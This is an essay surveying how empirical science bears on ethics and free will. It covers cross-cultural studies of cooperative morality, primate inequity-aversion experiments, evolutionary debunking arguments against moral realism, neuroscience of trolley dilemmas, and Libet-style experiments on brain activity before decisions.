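John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral rule is slighted or condemned by some society. Hume claimed in 1751 that nature had made moral feeling universal among humans. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tried to find out who was right. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperation, each of which solves a problem that game theorists have studied.

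Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested whether people in different societies approve of seven cooperative behaviors, including helping kin, returning favors and respecting others' property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen by an earlier project to represent the world's major regions, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. Of 962 such judgments, 961 were favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, though other paragraphs showed that they generally approved of respect for property.

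| Behavior | Societies (of 60) with evidence of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Bravery | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

Curry and colleagues concluded that Hume was right and Locke was wrong. The absence of counterexamples is impressive but does not quite establish universality, because the average society had evidence for only four or five of the seven behaviors. Some gaps probably reflect what anthropologists recorded, since societies described in more paragraphs also had evidence for more of the behaviors. Fairness was rare in the findings partly because the researchers excluded general praise for sharing, which was common. They and an independent coder also agreed poorly on what counted as fairness until they discussed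 their differences.

The categories are also broad. Avenging an injury counts as reciprocity, and refraining from theft counts as respect for property even if it applies only within one's own group. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies differed greatly in who could own what, and that some people could own others. They also had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, some putting family before the group and others the reverse, but they could not measure this.

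In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralize sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection with cooperation. He added that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any idea of duty, so a need for cooperation can't be enough to explain morality. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules may turn out to serve cooperation. The evidence depends partly on what one counts as moral. *Questioning origins* (2025) gives the example of Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who leave rules about purity and authority out of the moral core, whereas respect for superiors is one of Curry's seven moral rules.

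The survey also cannot show whether people inherit their moral feelings or learn them. Curry's theory allows for both. People in every society might have learned to approve of returning favors because they all face the problem of Hume's farmers and can all see the solution.

### Cucumbers and grapes

If other primates object to unfair treatment, part of the human sense of fairness may be older than human culture. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which pairs of capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens for food. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes the design. The monkeys usually cooperated when both received cucumber, but when one received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to trade or rejected her cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal took this as evidence of *inequity aversion*, a dislike of getting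 less than others.

A monkey might also refuse cucumber just because she has seen a grape and hoped to get it. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by showing the monkey a grape without giving it to a partner. Some experiments found that the partner made a difference and others did not. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species.

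They found no significant effect of unequal treatment. Drawing an animal's attention to better food raised the odds of a refusal by about two thirds, but once the better food was in view, whether a partner received it made no detectable difference. In humans, by contrast, similar experiments have found that comparison with a partner does have an effect of its own. In every culture studied so far, children as young as four will reject a smaller share than someone else's, even at a loss to themselves.

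The result is evidence against a widespread animal sense of fairness, at least in this kind of experiment, but it doesn't settle whether capuchins have one. The combined data include only 43 capuchins, and the estimate for the species is compatible with a sizable effect or none. Ritov and colleagues also had to leave out the studies of dogs, which measured refusals differently and often found inequity aversion. A later experiment, *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025), reports inequity aversion in another species. The evidence for reciprocity is more consistent. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025) notes that repeated experiments have confirmed that capuchins return favors of food, while their responses to inequity seem to vary with minor details of the setup.

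### Whether the hypotheses fit the science

The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have used evolution to argue against moral realism. Their arguments depend on specific hypotheses about how evolution shaped morality, and in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Levy and Levy (2020) doubt that these hypotheses are well supported.

Joyce proposes that natural selection gave people a distinct moral sense because the thought that something is *wrong* helps them resist temptations that would deprive them of the benefits of cooperation. Levy and Levy reply that people also need to resist temptation when they store food for the winter, so the same reasoning would predict a special sense of prudence. Joyce had relied on experiments by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, in which American children aged about three distinguished moral rules, such as those against hurting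 people, from conventions. But other researchers have since found that the distinction often appears at a much later age and varies between cultures. In one study, Indians treated as moral some food and clothing rules that Americans treated as conventions. Brain scans have not revealed a region that is active in all moral judgments and only in those, but this is a weaker objection than the others because, as Levy and Levy allow, natural selection could have put existing brain mechanisms to a new use.

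Street hypothesizes that natural selection explains why people almost everywhere see reasons to survive, to help their families and to repay those who treat them well. Levy and Levy suspect her of choosing convenient examples. Many people also believe that racism is deplorable and that future generations matter, and it is hard to see how those beliefs helped anyone's ancestors to reproduce. Hamilton's rule and tit-for-tat explain behavior, not beliefs, and Hamilton's rule even predicts conflict between parents and offspring when the fitness costs are high enough. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have also changed within a few generations, much too fast for natural selection to explain.

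Street has a partial answer, because she claims only that selection shaped basic tendencies, which culture and reflection can redirect. Fast moral change is evidence that people don't inherit a particular view of slavery, but they could still inherit a concern about harm and extend it to more people. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 94 societies to study 33 moral issues, and found that norms tend to move toward the side with better arguments based on harm, fairness and liberty. This is evidence of cultural change, but it doesn't explain why such arguments appeal to so many people.

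Levy and Levy also argue that there are few true moral universals. This conflicts with Curry's results less than it seems to, because societies could share Curry's seven values and still disagree about most particular cases. Curry and colleagues asked whether people approve of returning favors at all, while Levy and Levy point to experiments in which people from different societies divided money very differently, and to large differences in whom one may harm.

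If culture explains most of what people value, history and comparisons between societies are better evidence than the behavior of monkeys. The philosophical argument would also change, because social learning might respond to good reasons in a way that natural selection does not.

### What biology added to Hume and Smith

Hume had already seen that affection weakens from children to nephews to cousins. Hamilton's rule gives a reason, since relatedness (*r*) is 0.5 for children, 0.25 for nephews and 0.125 for cousins. Nobody could have found these fractions by thinking about affection, because they depend on each parent passing on half of its genes, which biologists learned from breeding experiments and microscopes. Another possible explanation for Hume's ranking is that people love the relatives they grow up with and learn to put them first. The two explanations are hard to separate by observing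 only humans. Squirrels that live alone and have no customs show that a preference for kin can exist without moral teaching, although nobody yet knows how they recognize their relatives.

Biology added less to Hume's account of the farmers. Game theorists found the exact condition under which helping benefits the helper, but they did so without experiments. The new idea was that returning favors doesn't require the farmers' foresight. If animals that return favors leave more offspring, the habit can spread among creatures that never think about next season. Only observation could establish whether any animals do return favors, or whether they share the human dislike of getting a smaller portion than someone else.

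Adam Smith could trust the reactions of his impartial spectator because he believed that a benevolent God had given people their moral feelings. Darwin explained those feelings by natural selection, which requires no benevolent purpose. An impartial spectator with the instincts of the worker bees in Darwin's example would approve of killing one's brothers. A philosopher could have imagined such a creature without studying bees, but it took evidence about the history of life to make it credible that human moral feelings have the same kind of origin as the bees' instincts.

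## Whether the causes of moral beliefs count against them

Natural selection shaped both our eyesight and our moral feelings, but we don't distrust our eyesight for that reason. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they could see where a cliff ended, so selection favored accurate eyesight. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, makes the same point with the example of boulders, then explains why morality seems different. If moral thinking spread because it made people cooperate, it could have spread whether or not any moral belief was true.

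A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its causes have no suitable connection to its truth. A simple example is the argument that a belief about the time is unjustified because it came from reading a stopped clock. In 2006 Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each published one of the two best-known debunking arguments about morality. Their arguments start from similar biology but reach different conclusions.

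### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about all kinds of value, including moral value. Realists in her sense think that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, even those we would have after thinking everything through.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which moral judgments people make.
2. According to moral realism, moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
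3. Either selection favored certain judgments because they were true, or it favored them for reasons unrelated to their truth.
4. If the reasons were unrelated to truth, most moral judgments are probably mistaken, unless there was an incredible coincidence.
5. The claim that selection favored judgments because they were true is a scientific hypothesis, and it is worse than its rival.
6. So if moral realism is true, most moral judgments are probably mistaken.

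Street supports the claim about selection by imagining the reverse of some common judgments about family and favors. People could have thought they owe more to strangers than to their children, or that a kindness is a reason to harm the person who did it. If these were the common judgments, she writes, that would be strong evidence against the claim. But people's actual judgments are roughly the ones that would have helped their ancestors leave descendants.

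Street thinks people inherited basic tendencies, which are unreflective pulls toward certain responses, like the pull a chimpanzee may feel toward helping another that has groomed it. With different pulls, people would have reached different considered judgments. If humans had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that killing another male's young was called for, and the mothers wouldn't hold it against them.

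Suppose natural selection influenced people's moral beliefs in ways that have nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. There are so many possible moral codes that it would take astonishing luck for selection to have pushed people toward the correct one.

A realist might answer that people can reflect on their moral judgments and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed what people value. But people can only test a moral judgment against their other moral judgments and the non-moral facts. If most of the judgments they start with are wrong, they will be using mistaken judgments to correct other mistaken judgments.

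Realists can instead say that selection did favor true judgments. Derek Parfit suggested that humans might owe their success to their ability to respond to reasons, as giraffes owe theirs to their long necks. Street calls this the *tracking account*. On her alternative, the *adaptive link account*, a moral judgment connects a situation with a useful response, somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. The judgment need not be true to do this.

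She gives three reasons to prefer her adaptive link account. First, it is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent moral truths. Second, it has a clearer mechanism. Animals benefit from noticing fires and predators, which can kill them, but most gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency radio waves. Nobody has explained how failing to notice an independent moral truth would have harmed anyone's ancestors. Third, it explains why people hold the particular moral beliefs they do, including some that many now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

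In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga objects to Street's appeal to simplicity. Street wants to show that realism leads to an unacceptable result, so she has to assume for the sake of argument that there are independent moral truths. She can't then criticize the tracking account for making that extra assumption. Her other two reasons don't depend on this criticism. In particular, the tracking account doesn't explain why the moral truths should so closely resemble the beliefs that kin selection and reciprocity would have produced anyway.

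### Joyce's pill

Joyce asks what you should think if you learned that someone had slipped you a pill that made you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. The belief may still be true, but you would have to look for evidence before trusting it again. A pill for a single belief is a poor model for all of morality, so Joyce also imagines one that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general, with random events around them determining which ones.

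Joyce's second pill reflects his view that natural selection gave people moral concepts, such as the concept of wrongness, whereas Street thinks it gave them tendencies to approve of some things more than others. Sinclair notes that neither hypothesis explains every moral judgment. Someone can have the concept of wrongness and a strong preference for her family, and still have no view about eating meat. Both arguments therefore need the further claim that whatever else shaped people's moral judgments, such as upbringing, was also unconnected with moral truth.

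Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified because people have "no grounds one way or another" for holding them. According to the lecture notes *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), he then combines this result with other considerations to argue that moral judgments are probably false. Joyce still thinks that moral intuitions are untrustworthy. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) describes this as one of three independent arguments against the existence of moral facts in Joyce's recent book. Jaquet finds none of them persuasive.

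Street, by contrast, finds it far-fetched that most moral judgments are mistaken, and takes this as a reason to reject realism. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, divides moral realism into four claims: that we should interpret moral language literally, that moral claims express beliefs, that some moral claims are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on minds or language. Street accepts the third claim and rejects the fourth. On the kind of view she favors, a value judgment is true for a person if that person would still accept it after making all their value judgments consistent with one another and with the facts. Moral truths then depend on the attitudes people start with, many of which came from natural selection, so it is no coincidence that these truths resemble what selection would lead us to believe.

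People can still hold mistaken moral beliefs on this view. A man who thinks it is acceptable to treat outsiders badly is mistaken if he would give up that belief after thinking it through. But if someone's cruel values were perfectly consistent and would survive any amount of reflection, he would not be making a mistake. Realists find this conclusion unacceptable, so they look for a fault in the argument.

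### Whether the match needs to be a coincidence

David Enoch argued in 2010 that selection could have led people to true moral beliefs without favoring them because they were true. His argument assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection tended to make people value something good, because it favored judgments that helped them survive. Philosophers call this a *third-factor explanation* because a third thing, here the value of survival, explains why the beliefs match the truths.

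Erik Wielenberg, also in 2010, used rights as his example. A creature needs a fairly sophisticated mind to believe that it has rights, and Wielenberg thinks that any creature with such a mind does have them. If he is correct, a creature's belief that it has rights is always true, whatever caused the belief.

Both explanations assume a moral truth. Street thinks this begs the question, because selection would have made people believe that survival is good whether or not it was true. Similarly, someone who learns that she took a Napoleon pill might reply that the pill must have been reliable, because Napoleon did lose. She may be right about the battle, but she can't use that belief as evidence that the pill is reliable.

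The realist has a better case if the question is only whether the debunker's argument is valid. Sinclair imagines a bystander who judges that an act of torture is wrong because it causes agony that the victim does not want. The agony and the way evolution makes people react to it are enough to explain her judgment. But if the agony is what makes the act wrong, then an act that wasn't wrong wouldn't have caused it, and she wouldn't have objected. Her judgment therefore depends on the moral facts, even though the explanation doesn't mention them. The example assumes that agony is what makes the torture wrong, but Sinclair considers this legitimate because the debunker has to show that no such connection exists. The argument gives little reassurance to anyone who already doubts that agony is bad.

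The value of survival also seems too weak to explain why people's moral beliefs in particular should be true. Cheating, stealing and favoring oneself can help people survive, and most realists would not want to conclude that beliefs approving of them are true too.

Other realists begin with pain, since its badness seems harder to doubt. Street asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the person feeling it dislikes it. If so, the badness of pain depends on an attitude after all. If not, a person could enjoy pain, perhaps with the help of a drug, and it is hard to see why the sensation alone would give him a reason to avoid it. A realist can accept that pain depends on how it feels to the sufferer and claim only that it is bad whatever anyone *believes* about it. This is a weaker form of realism than the one Street defined, but it may be all that some realists had in mind.

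### Whether the argument proves too much

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, finds two principles in debunkers' writings. The first is that people should give up a belief unless they have good reason to think it is true, and the second is that they should give it up if they have good reason to think it is mistaken. In either case the reason has to be independent of the beliefs in question, or a realist could answer that survival is good.

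Debunkers can easily challenge moral beliefs by demanding an independent reason to think they are true, but the same demand applies to much more than morality. Nobody can show that sight, hearing and touch are reliable without relying on at least one of them, so we would also have to give up our beliefs about the physical world, including the belief that evolution occurred. An argument that depends on this demand is ordinary skepticism and doesn't need a biological premise.

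Vavova thinks the debunker should accept the principle that one needs evidence of a mistake, but this evidence is hard to get. The fact that selection favored useful beliefs is evidence of a mistake only if useful moral beliefs differ from true ones, and one can't compare the two without knowing something about the true ones. For example, suspicion of people who look different may have been useful but wrong, but calling it wrong is a moral judgment, and debunkers have asked us to set all moral judgments aside. If they relax this rule, realists can again say that survival is good and pain is bad.

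Vavova's conclusion may set too high a standard for evidence. If a neurologist tells a patient that a disease has destroyed her capacity for moral reasoning, she surely has some reason to doubt her moral beliefs, even though she can't use any of them to work out which are wrong. Vavova could answer that we understand the diagnosis because we can compare the patient with healthy people, whose moral reasoning we trust. We have no such group if the cause affected everybody.

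That answer helps explain why Vavova expects narrow debunking arguments to work better than broad ones. She cites an experiment in which employers received job applications identical except for the names, and favored applicants with stereotypically white names over those with stereotypically black ones. Even without knowing whether racial bias evolved, an employer who learns of this result has good reason to distrust her own rankings, because she already believes that an applicant's race is irrelevant to the job.

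### Reason as a by-product

People can do astrophysics, although selection did not favor their ancestors for being good at it. A moral realist may say the same of ethics. On this view, selection made people good at reasoning because reasoning helped them hunt, plan and argue, and they later used this ability to discover moral truths that had never affected anyone's chances of survival.

Street replies that the same dilemma arises for whatever ability people started with. If that ability had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be remarkable if it turned out to be suited to finding moral truth, just as it would be remarkable if an eye developed as a side effect of something unrelated to seeing. If the original ability already included some grasp of moral truth, realists have to explain how that grasp evolved, which leads them back to the tracking account.

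The comparison with an eye assumes that finding moral truths requires a specialized faculty. A realist could deny this, since people use the same general reasoning in chess, law and number theory. That reasoning is enough to discover that two moral beliefs conflict, but it may not be enough to decide which to give up, or to supply the moral premises it has to start from. Physicists can test their starting assumptions by observation, which is why astrophysics isn't just a more consistent version of what people believed about the sky ten thousand years ago. The by-product reply therefore depends on whether people can recognize some moral premises as true through reason, without relying on inherited feelings, which biology doesn't settle.

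### Whether the biology does any work

Street ends her paper by saying that her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". She thinks that any good scientific explanation of moral judgments that didn't mention independent moral truths would, in principle, cause the same problem. Joyce wrote in 2016 that such arguments don't, strictly speaking, need their evolutionary part. Artiga suggests that anyone who doubts the biology can assume it for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

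If they are right, a philosopher could have made the argument long before Darwin, by saying that if people would hold the same moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true, they aren't justified in holding them. Biologists have no special authority on whether that claim is true, and Street presents her own argument as conditional on evolutionary claims that she admits are speculative.

Still, a conditional gives people reason to doubt their moral beliefs only if they have some reason to accept its "if" part. Someone could have slipped you a Napoleon pill, but that possibility alone is no reason to reconsider your beliefs about Waterloo. Finding the empty packet with your name on it would be. Debunkers who rely on the mere possibility are making the general skeptical argument that Vavova describes. Street's argument instead depends on two claims about what happened: that the causes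 had an extensive influence on moral judgments, and that they explain those judgments better than the tracking account does.

In *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, Isserow (2019) thinks the evidence for the debunkers' hypotheses is far from compelling. Even if people needed help to resist the temptation to cheat, as Joyce supposes, emotions could have provided it without moral beliefs. The economist Robert Frank had proposed that guilt stops people from cheating their partners, and that blushing and other involuntary signs show others whom to trust. Joyce also holds that morality requires language. But people need to cooperate quite well to develop a language, so by the time they could have had moral beliefs in Joyce's sense, they may not have needed such beliefs to cooperate.

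*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* reaches a similar verdict on both Joyce's and Street's hypotheses. Isserow suspects that current evidence can't determine whether moral thinking has the kind of history that would undermine it, but she argues that this uncertainty may itself be a problem for moral knowledge. Similarly, if there were an even chance that you had taken a Napoleon pill, you would want to check a history book even though you didn't know whether you had taken it.

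Beliefs about special duties to kin are a good test because biologists can explain them better than most moral beliefs. One example is the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Someone who had never heard of genes could suggest that people believe this because parents love their children and people tend to approve of what they already want to do. On that explanation, they would hold the belief even if it were false. If the argument against such beliefs requires only a possible explanation, David Hume already knew enough to make it.

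Small children depend on particular adults and are likely to suffer if nobody in particular is responsible for them. Another possible explanation is that people noticed this and concluded, with good reason, that parents have special duties. Evidence about kin selection bears on which explanation is correct. The Yukon squirrels' preference for kin, for example, can't depend on any such reasoning.

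Yet many people believe that adoptive parents owe their children just as much as other parents do. The child's dependence predicts this belief, but genetic relatedness doesn't. A debunker could answer that natural selection attached parental feelings to the children a person raises, because in the past these were usually the person's biological children. That is plausible, but it is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence. So far, the biology gives us some reason to doubt that blood ties create duties by themselves, but much less reason to doubt that people have special duties to the children in their care.

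Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that sweeping debunking arguments face one of two problems. Either the cause they cite isn't a main basis for the beliefs, or it is but doesn't make them unjustified. For example, genetic relatedness may not be the main basis for beliefs about adoptive parents, and the dependence of children is a good basis for beliefs about care.

Natural selection can't easily explain the recent spread of the belief that all human beings deserve equal respect. A realist may say that people reasoned their way to it. A debunker could argue that trade and travel extended sympathies people already had, and would have done so whether or not the belief is true. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence about how people changed their minds. That evidence might be hard to interpret, because reading about the suffering of slaves could both arouse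 a reader's sympathy and give her a good reason to oppose slavery.

How much the biology matters thus depends on what the debunker wants to show. A debunker who thinks that *no* independent moral truth could help explain a belief is using evolution only as an example, and could replace it with another theory of where the belief came from. But to discredit partiality toward kin while keeping the belief that a stranger's pain matters, a debunker needs to know that the two beliefs have different causes.

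### Dilemmas in the brain scanner

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have tried to use science in this more selective way to cast doubt on *deontological* intuitions, such as the intuition that an act can be wrong even if it has the best consequences. Both favor *utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

Their main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to turn a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, although this would also kill one person and save five.

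In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues ran two experiments, each scanning the brains of nine people while they considered 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if, roughly, it involved directly and seriously harming a particular person, as in the footbridge case. They called turning the switch "impersonal" because it only redirects an existing threat.

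Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion, including part of the medial frontal gyrus, and less activity in areas associated with working memory. In the second experiment, people who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than those who disapproved. Greene and colleagues suggested that people who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

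In *A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reexamined the result about response times by looking at each dilemma individually. They found that the difference came from a few cases in which almost everybody quickly rejected the harm, such as one in which an architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. When they removed these cases, the effect disappeared. Greene accepted the criticism and pointed to a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their other answers. The scans were a separate result, but they came from only 18 people and could show only which brain activity accompanied a judgment.

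Patients with brain damage offer better evidence about causes. *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Such patients usually feel less guilt, embarrassment and compassion. The study compared the six with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had none.

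The three groups gave similar answers to impersonal dilemmas, and to personal ones in which the harm was plainly selfish. In hard cases, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone hiding with it, the six patients approved of the harm considerably more often than the other two groups. This suggests that emotion helps cause people to reject such acts, though six patients is a very small sample. The result doesn't show who judged correctly. The patients may have seen the dilemmas more clearly, or they may have lost something that good judgment requires.

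Singer and Greene combined such findings with an evolutionary explanation. People have always been able to kill by shoving and hitting, so selection could have given them a strong aversion to doing so, but not to flipping switches. In a 2005 article, Singer argued that it can't matter morally whether someone kills "in a way that was possible a million years ago" or in a way that became possible only recently. If that difference alone explains the two reactions, the reaction to the footbridge case is no reason to reject utilitarianism.

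Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans contribute nothing to this argument. As he reconstructs it, deontological intuitions respond to whatever makes a harm "personal", and whether a harm is personal in this sense is morally irrelevant, so we shouldn't trust those intuitions. The argument depends on the claim of moral irrelevance, which we assess by thinking about cases, not by looking at scans. Once we have decided whether the factor is irrelevant, it makes no difference which part of the brain was active.

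Berker also doubted that the personal and impersonal cases line up with the two moral theories. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a large turntable in the path of a trolley. A bystander can push the turntable to move them to safety, but the turntable will crush someone next to it. The harm is direct and physical, yet many people would find pushing the turntable acceptable.

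Vavova raises a related objection to the evolutionary premise. If we can't find a moral difference between pushing a man and turning a switch, we have reason to think one of our reactions is mistaken, even without an evolutionary explanation. If we do need that explanation, it is hard to stop it from undermining utilitarian intuitions too. Concern for everybody's welfare may be a reasoned extension of concern for family and friends, and so have the same suspect origin.

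Replying in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene agreed that science can't yield a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but argued that it can still help us reach one. Suppose researchers find that juries are more likely to sentence a defendant to death if he is of a particular race. To conclude that the juries are acting wrongly, we need the moral premise that race should make no difference. Nearly everybody already accepts that premise, and we learn from the research that juries are violating it.

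Experiments on the footbridge case have this structure. In a 2009 study, Greene and colleagues gave different versions of the case to different people. About 31 percent approved of pushing the man by hand, and 33 percent approved of pushing him with a pole. About 60 percent approved when an agent turned a switch that dropped him through a trapdoor. It made little difference whether the switch was on the bridge or far away. People were evidently reacting less to touch or distance than to what Greene calls *personal force*, the use of one's own muscles to move the victim. Few philosophers would defend a moral principle that forbids pushing the man with a pole but permits dropping him through a trapdoor.

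This partly answers Berker's objection. Someone has to judge that personal force is irrelevant, but discovering that people's judgments depend on it took observation. The observations came from questionnaires, however, and would have been just as informative without brain scanners. They also do not refute deontology. Even with the trapdoor, about 40 percent disapproved, perhaps because they object to using a man's body to stop a trolley, which many philosophers consider a morally relevant difference.

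Another of Greene's arguments relies more on psychology. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Emotional reactions are the automatic settings, and they work well in situations for which evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us. Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they also worked well in situations for which none of these had prepared us. He concludes that we should rely more on deliberate reasoning, the manual mode, for unfamiliar problems. Psychologists can help establish which judgments are automatic and what experience shaped them, but they can't establish that a deontologist is using the wrong mode, because people can also reason carefully to the conclusion that they shouldn't kill one person to save five.

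### What a closed deliberation could have argued in 1850

Philosophers in 1850, nine years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, could have proposed that moral beliefs are unjustified if people would hold them whether or not they were true. They could also have raised most of the objections to this claim, including that the same standard would undermine trust in the senses.

They would even have had a candidate for the "if" part, since Hume had explained moral approval by sympathy, without supposing that anyone perceives independent moral facts. But religious philosophers had a rival explanation, that God gave people a conscience so that they would know right from wrong. If so, the causes of moral beliefs are closely connected with their truth, and a debunking argument fails at the first step. The group could have debated whether God exists, but they couldn't have consulted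 the evidence that later made natural selection a credible alternative, or learned which moral beliefs selection was likely to have shaped.

The group would have been better placed to question particular intuitions. They knew about railways, so one of them could have invented the trolley problem. She could have imagined pushing the man with her hands, pushing him with a pole, and dropping him through a trapdoor, and noticed that she minded the trapdoor less. She could also have asked her colleagues, but they might all have shared a reaction that other people lacked. If someone had asked her why the trapdoor seemed less bad, she might have sincerely given an explanation unrelated to the actual cause of her reaction.

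## Brain activity before a decision and the question of free will

In a letter of 1674, Baruch Spinoza imagined a stone that could think as it flew through the air. If it noticed its own effort to keep moving but knew nothing about the hand that threw it, it would believe it was moving freely. Spinoza thought people make the same mistake, feeling free because they know what they want and do but not the causes. He based this on a general argument that everything has a cause that makes it happen, not on observations of the brain.

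In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the position and motion of every particle. If he was right, determinism is true. David Hume had already argued in 1748 that determinism need not worry anyone, because people are free if they can act as they choose, and everybody who isn't a prisoner in chains can do that. This is a form of compatibilism, which a majority of philosophers favored in the 2020 survey and which libertarians reject.

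This is a disagreement about what freedom requires, and it is hard to see how a brain recording could settle it. But an experiment can test another belief many people hold, that when someone lifts a hand on a whim, a conscious decision comes first and starts everything else.

### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that the electrical potential at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative before a person makes a voluntary movement, sometimes starting more than a second ahead. They called this the *readiness potential*. Other brain activity hides it in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

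The physiologist Benjamin Libet wondered whether people are already aware, a second before they move, that they want to. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) describes how he and his colleagues tried to find out. They tested six students but could use little of the data from one, whose readiness potentials were too weak. Each student sat in a reclining chair about two meters from a small round screen. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but took 2.56 seconds to go around. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, and electrodes on the right forearm registered the start of muscle activity.

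The student let the spot go around once and then, whenever she felt like it, quickly flexed her right wrist or fingers. The researchers encouraged the students not to plan ahead and to "let the urge to act appear on its own". A few seconds after each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers averaged over each series of forty movements to get one readiness potential and one time of awareness.

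The researchers also checked how well the students could use the clock. In some series the students didn't move but received a faint pulse on the back of the hand at unpredictable times. On average, they reported the pulse about 50 milliseconds too early. In other series they reported when they had actually moved.

| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins (series with some planning ahead) | about 1,000 milliseconds |
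| Readiness potential begins (series with only spontaneous movements) | about 550 milliseconds |
| Reported awareness of wanting to move | about 200 milliseconds |
| Reported awareness of moving | about 85 milliseconds |

For spontaneous movements, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the moment the students said they became aware of wanting to move. Its average onset came before the reported awareness in every series. Correcting for the error measured with the pulses moves the awareness to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which makes the gap slightly larger.

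Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least prepares to start it, before the person is aware of any decision. They thought consciousness could still play a role, because the 150 to 200 milliseconds between awareness and movement seemed long enough for a person to *veto* the movement. Some students had noticed an urge, suppressed it and waited for another. Libet and colleagues also exempted actions that people deliberate about beforehand, which their experiment didn't test.

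The veto is a weak defense of free will for anyone who thinks an act isn't free if brain activity precedes the conscious decision, because brain activity could precede the veto too. In a 2010 experiment, Walsh and colleagues looked for such activity in 14 people who sometimes stopped themselves from pressing a key at the last moment. A brain signal associated with inhibition began about 12 milliseconds before the reported intention to move. That difference is far too small to establish which came first, but the result doesn't support the idea that the veto starts in consciousness.

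### Predicting which button someone will press

The readiness potential precedes a movement but does not show what the person is choosing between. In a 2008 experiment reported in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues scanned 14 people and analyzed the data from 12. The participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they made the decision. In about 90 percent of trials, they placed the decision within the last second before the press.

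The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which lag brain activity by a few seconds. A computer program learned to distinguish the patterns that preceded left and right presses. In the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, the patterns differed 7 seconds before the decision. Allowing for the lag, Soon and colleagues estimated that the relevant activity occurred up to 10 seconds before people were aware of deciding, which is too long a gap to be explained by errors in reading a clock.

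But the early predictions were only about 60 percent accurate, according to *NeuroPhilosophy and Free Will*, a review of the field, and guessing would be right half the time. That level of accuracy doesn't show that people have no choice. The program did pick up something about the particular occasion, but a slight early leaning, which the person later acts on or overrides, would be enough to explain the result. In a press release distributed by the German news service idw, the researchers warned that they had not finally ruled out free will, because they didn't know whether people could still reverse a decision that the brain had prepared in this way.

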